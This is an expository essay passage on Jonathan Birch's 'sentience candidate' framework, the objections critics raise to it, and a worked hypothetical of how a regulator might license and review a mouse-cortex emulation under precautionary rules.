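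Reviewers under these designs will face a question about suffering that science cannot settle. Birch proposes a way to act without an answer in his *Précis of The Edge of Sentience* (2025), which is to ask whether something is a "sentience candidate", an "investigation priority" or neither, instead of whether it is sentient.

A being is a sentience candidate if the evidence makes its sentience a realistic possibility that would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough for people to identify welfare risks and design precautions. A realistic possibility needn't be likely. One scale used in British government applies the term only from 40%, which Birch thinks is too demanding. An investigation priority falls short of these conditions, but further research could plausibly change that, and human activity affects it in ways that might call for precautions. In Birch's assessment, adult insects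 are candidates, while insect larvae, spiders and roundworms are investigation priorities.

To decide what is realistic, he looks for theories that scientists can agree to take seriously while disagreeing about which is right. These range from theories on which sentience requires brain mechanisms found only in primates to theories on which a midbrain is enough, or any structure that does similar work, such as one in the insect brain. Theories outside this range, like the view that all living things feel, may deserve discussion, but he would not base policy on them.

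Birch says a complete emulation of a mouse, moving around in a virtual or robotic body, would be a sentience candidate if it behaved in the ways that make living mice candidates. He accepts that sentience might depend on details too fine for the emulation to include, but he would not rely on that possibility.

Being a candidate does not guarantee any particular protection. It means that people who put the being at risk must consider what precautions would be proportionate. Birch rejects bans at the first sign of risk, partly because they never win broad agreement. He suggests four tests for a proposed precaution:

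- **Permissibility in principle:** whether it is compatible with human rights and the society's shared values
- **Adequacy:** whether it brings the risk down to an acceptable level or, failing that, as low as any permissible option can
- **Reasonable necessity:** whether it avoids imposing costs beyond those needed for adequacy
- **Consistency:** whether it fits the way people treat comparable risks, or there is a good reason for the difference

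An expert can estimate how far a precaution would reduce a risk, but how much risk to accept depends on values. If experts decide that too, their own values determine policy without any democratic check, which Birch calls the "tyranny of expert values". His example is the closure of British schools in March 2020. The scientists who advised it had implicitly judged that protecting intensive care from being overwhelmed mattered more than the harm to children. Birch thinks a few advisers should not have had to make that judgement for everybody, though he does not say they were wrong. He would not give the decision to ethicists either, since they can explain a conflict of values but have no special authority to resolve it.

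Birch would give the judgement to a citizens' panel of at least 150 people, chosen at random to resemble the population. They would hear from experts, deliberate in groups of 10 to 25, and vote on each test. Elected politicians could still reject or amend the result. Birch doesn't want to leave the whole question to them, because such matters seldom decide elections, and animals and AI systems can't vote.

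### Objections to the framework

Under Birch's scheme, experts decide whether something is a sentience candidate, and a panel of citizens decides only what to do about it. This division addresses the worry that citizens are unqualified to judge disputes about the brain. Birch had a similar worry until he took part in public dialogues on genome editing in 2021 and 2022, where people deferred to the experts on science but disagreed with them about values.

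*Sentience and society*, a commentary in the journal *Mind & Language*, argues that this division takes too little account of the values involved in science itself. Birch already partly concedes this in his book, where he writes that calling something a candidate always involves a value judgement about which evidence it would be irresponsible to ignore. A gate should therefore require the experts to publish their reasons as well as their verdict.

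In a 2026 commentary, Farhan Lakhany argues that Birch's framework cannot both guide action and stay neutral between theories. If the view that all life is conscious counts as a reason for precautions, every plant is a candidate and the framework gives no guidance. If Birch excludes that view for lack of scientific evidence, he has taken a side. Birch's book suggests that someone who believes bacteria feel can still admit that the belief is too speculative to base a policy on. Not every believer will admit that, but a regulator has to exclude some theories, or it would have to regulate even the use of yeast in baking.

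Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, point out that whoever draws up the list of options controls much of the result. Birch would guard against this by publishing the list well before the panel meets and letting outsiders add any feasible option. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong also object that it would be a huge burden to hold separate panels for every policy and every kind of being, and to reconvene them whenever the evidence changes. Birch's partial answer is that universities and funders could apply his four tests in small committees with some lay members.

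Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong also expect panels to favour humans. Birch would let a panel recruit members to speak for animals or AI systems, but would not require it. He accepts this because he wants the public to have confidence in the result. The two critics calculate that if insects have a 10% chance of being sentient, and a millionth of a human's sentience, a panel that represented every species fairly would have about a hundred members speaking for insects for each one speaking for people. Nobody is likely to convene such a panel, but the calculation illustrates how much the meaning of "proportionate" depends on who is judging. The legal scholar Adenitire has a related concern that Birch, by seeking agreement among people with very different views, risks settling for the lowest level of protection they can all accept. Birch admits that his principles are thin and presents them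 as a minimum.

### A mouse cortex with a body

A hypothetical project shows how a regulator could combine these designs. A laboratory has built an emulation of a mouse's cortex with 10 million neurons and wants to connect it to a simulated body with whiskers, to study how mice find their way by touch. In a living mouse, the brainstem regulates sleep and waking and relays signals between body and cortex. The laboratory has no map of the brainstem, so its engineers have written a controller to do those jobs.

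The law in this example covers any model with at least a million neurons copied from a mammal, and neurons in linked programs count toward the same total. The law presumes that such a model is a sentience candidate, and the laboratory needs permission before running it.

1. **Registration.** The laboratory submits its scan records, a list of the brain regions in the model, a plan of the connections to the body, and its reasons for doing the research. An official checks the neuron count. It is ten times the limit, so the laboratory may not start.
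2. **Rebuttal.** The laboratory argues that a cortex without a real brainstem cannot feel. The law allows an exemption only if the model lacks every structure that a credible theory connects with feeling.
3. **Expert finding.** Scientists with no stake in the project reject the argument. Some credible theories connect feeling with the cortex itself, and the controller does part of a brainstem's work. Birch's brainstem test for organoids likewise accepts an artificial equivalent.
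4. **Choice of precautions.** A citizens' panel has already decided how much risk is acceptable in projects of this type, since convening 150 people for each one would be impractical. A small committee with lay members uses that decision to compare the options.
5. **Decision.** The committee publishes its conditions and its reasons, and the laboratory may start only if it accepts the conditions.

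The committee considers three options, all of them permissible in principle.

| Option | Adequate? | Reasonably necessary? | Consistent with the rules for living mice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | No | Yes, as it imposes no costs | No |
| Ban the project | Yes | No, as the study needs touch but not pain | No, as a similar study of living mice could get a licence |
| Remove damage signals and limit running time | Yes, in the committee's judgement | Yes | Yes |

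It chooses the third. The laboratory must disconnect the signals that would indicate damage to the body. The emulation may run for a total of 10 simulated hours across all copies. An outside body keeps the logs, and the permission expires after two years.

Some risk remains after the committee removes the damage signals. Birch warns against treating sentience as only pain, and an emulation that cannot feel an injury might still be frightened. The committee therefore also limits the running time.

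### What happens when the evidence changes

The law requires a review when the laboratory has used half its allowance. After five simulated hours, the laboratory asks for 100 more and for permission to restore the damage signals, because a drug company wants to test painkillers on the emulation.

Two new studies, also invented, are relevant to the request. In one, pieces of living mouse cortex with as few as 400,000 neurons can sustain a pattern of activity that many scientists associate with distress, even without signals from the body. In the other, researchers look for the same pattern in the cerebellum and do not find it.

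The reviewers refuse the request and cut the laboratory's remaining five hours to one. They tighten the gate by lowering the registration limit from a million neurons to 300,000, which leaves a margin below the smallest piece in the first study. They also relax it by exempting models that contain only a cerebellum, so laboratories that use these models no longer have to argue their case each time.

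This result follows from the legislature's decision, when it created the gate, to list the kinds of finding that could change a limit. All of them concern which circuits might be enough for suffering or how well the precautions work. The committee can consider benefits, such as the hope of better painkillers, when it chooses precautions within the limits, but it cannot raise the limits because of them. If the legislature wants to accept more risk of suffering in exchange for new drugs, it has to do so explicitly by changing the law.

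Holding the review at five hours also helps because the laboratory still has permitted work to do, so the reviewers aren't deciding whether to shut down a project that has already halted. If they can't agree, the existing conditions continue until the permission lapses, and the laboratory gains nothing by prolonging the argument. Birch's "run-ahead principle" supports reviewing even earlier. It holds that regulation should be stricter than current technology alone would justify, to allow for credible future developments. A legislature could apply it by requiring another review before anyone adds a copied brainstem to the model.

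The reviewers must also consider at every review whether to tighten the limits, and publish their reasons if they decide against it. If they could only keep or relax a limit, it could loosen over time but never tighten, even if every review were honest.

Tightening will still be the hardest power to use. The laboratory and the drug company can lobby against stricter limits, and nobody will lobby for them on the emulation's behalf unless the law appoints someone. If the new evidence is right, the emulation most likely to be suffering is the one already running, so applying stricter limits only to new projects, as reviewers may be tempted to do, would not protect it. The original permission therefore has to state that its conditions can become stricter before it expires, so that the laboratory knows this before it spends the money.
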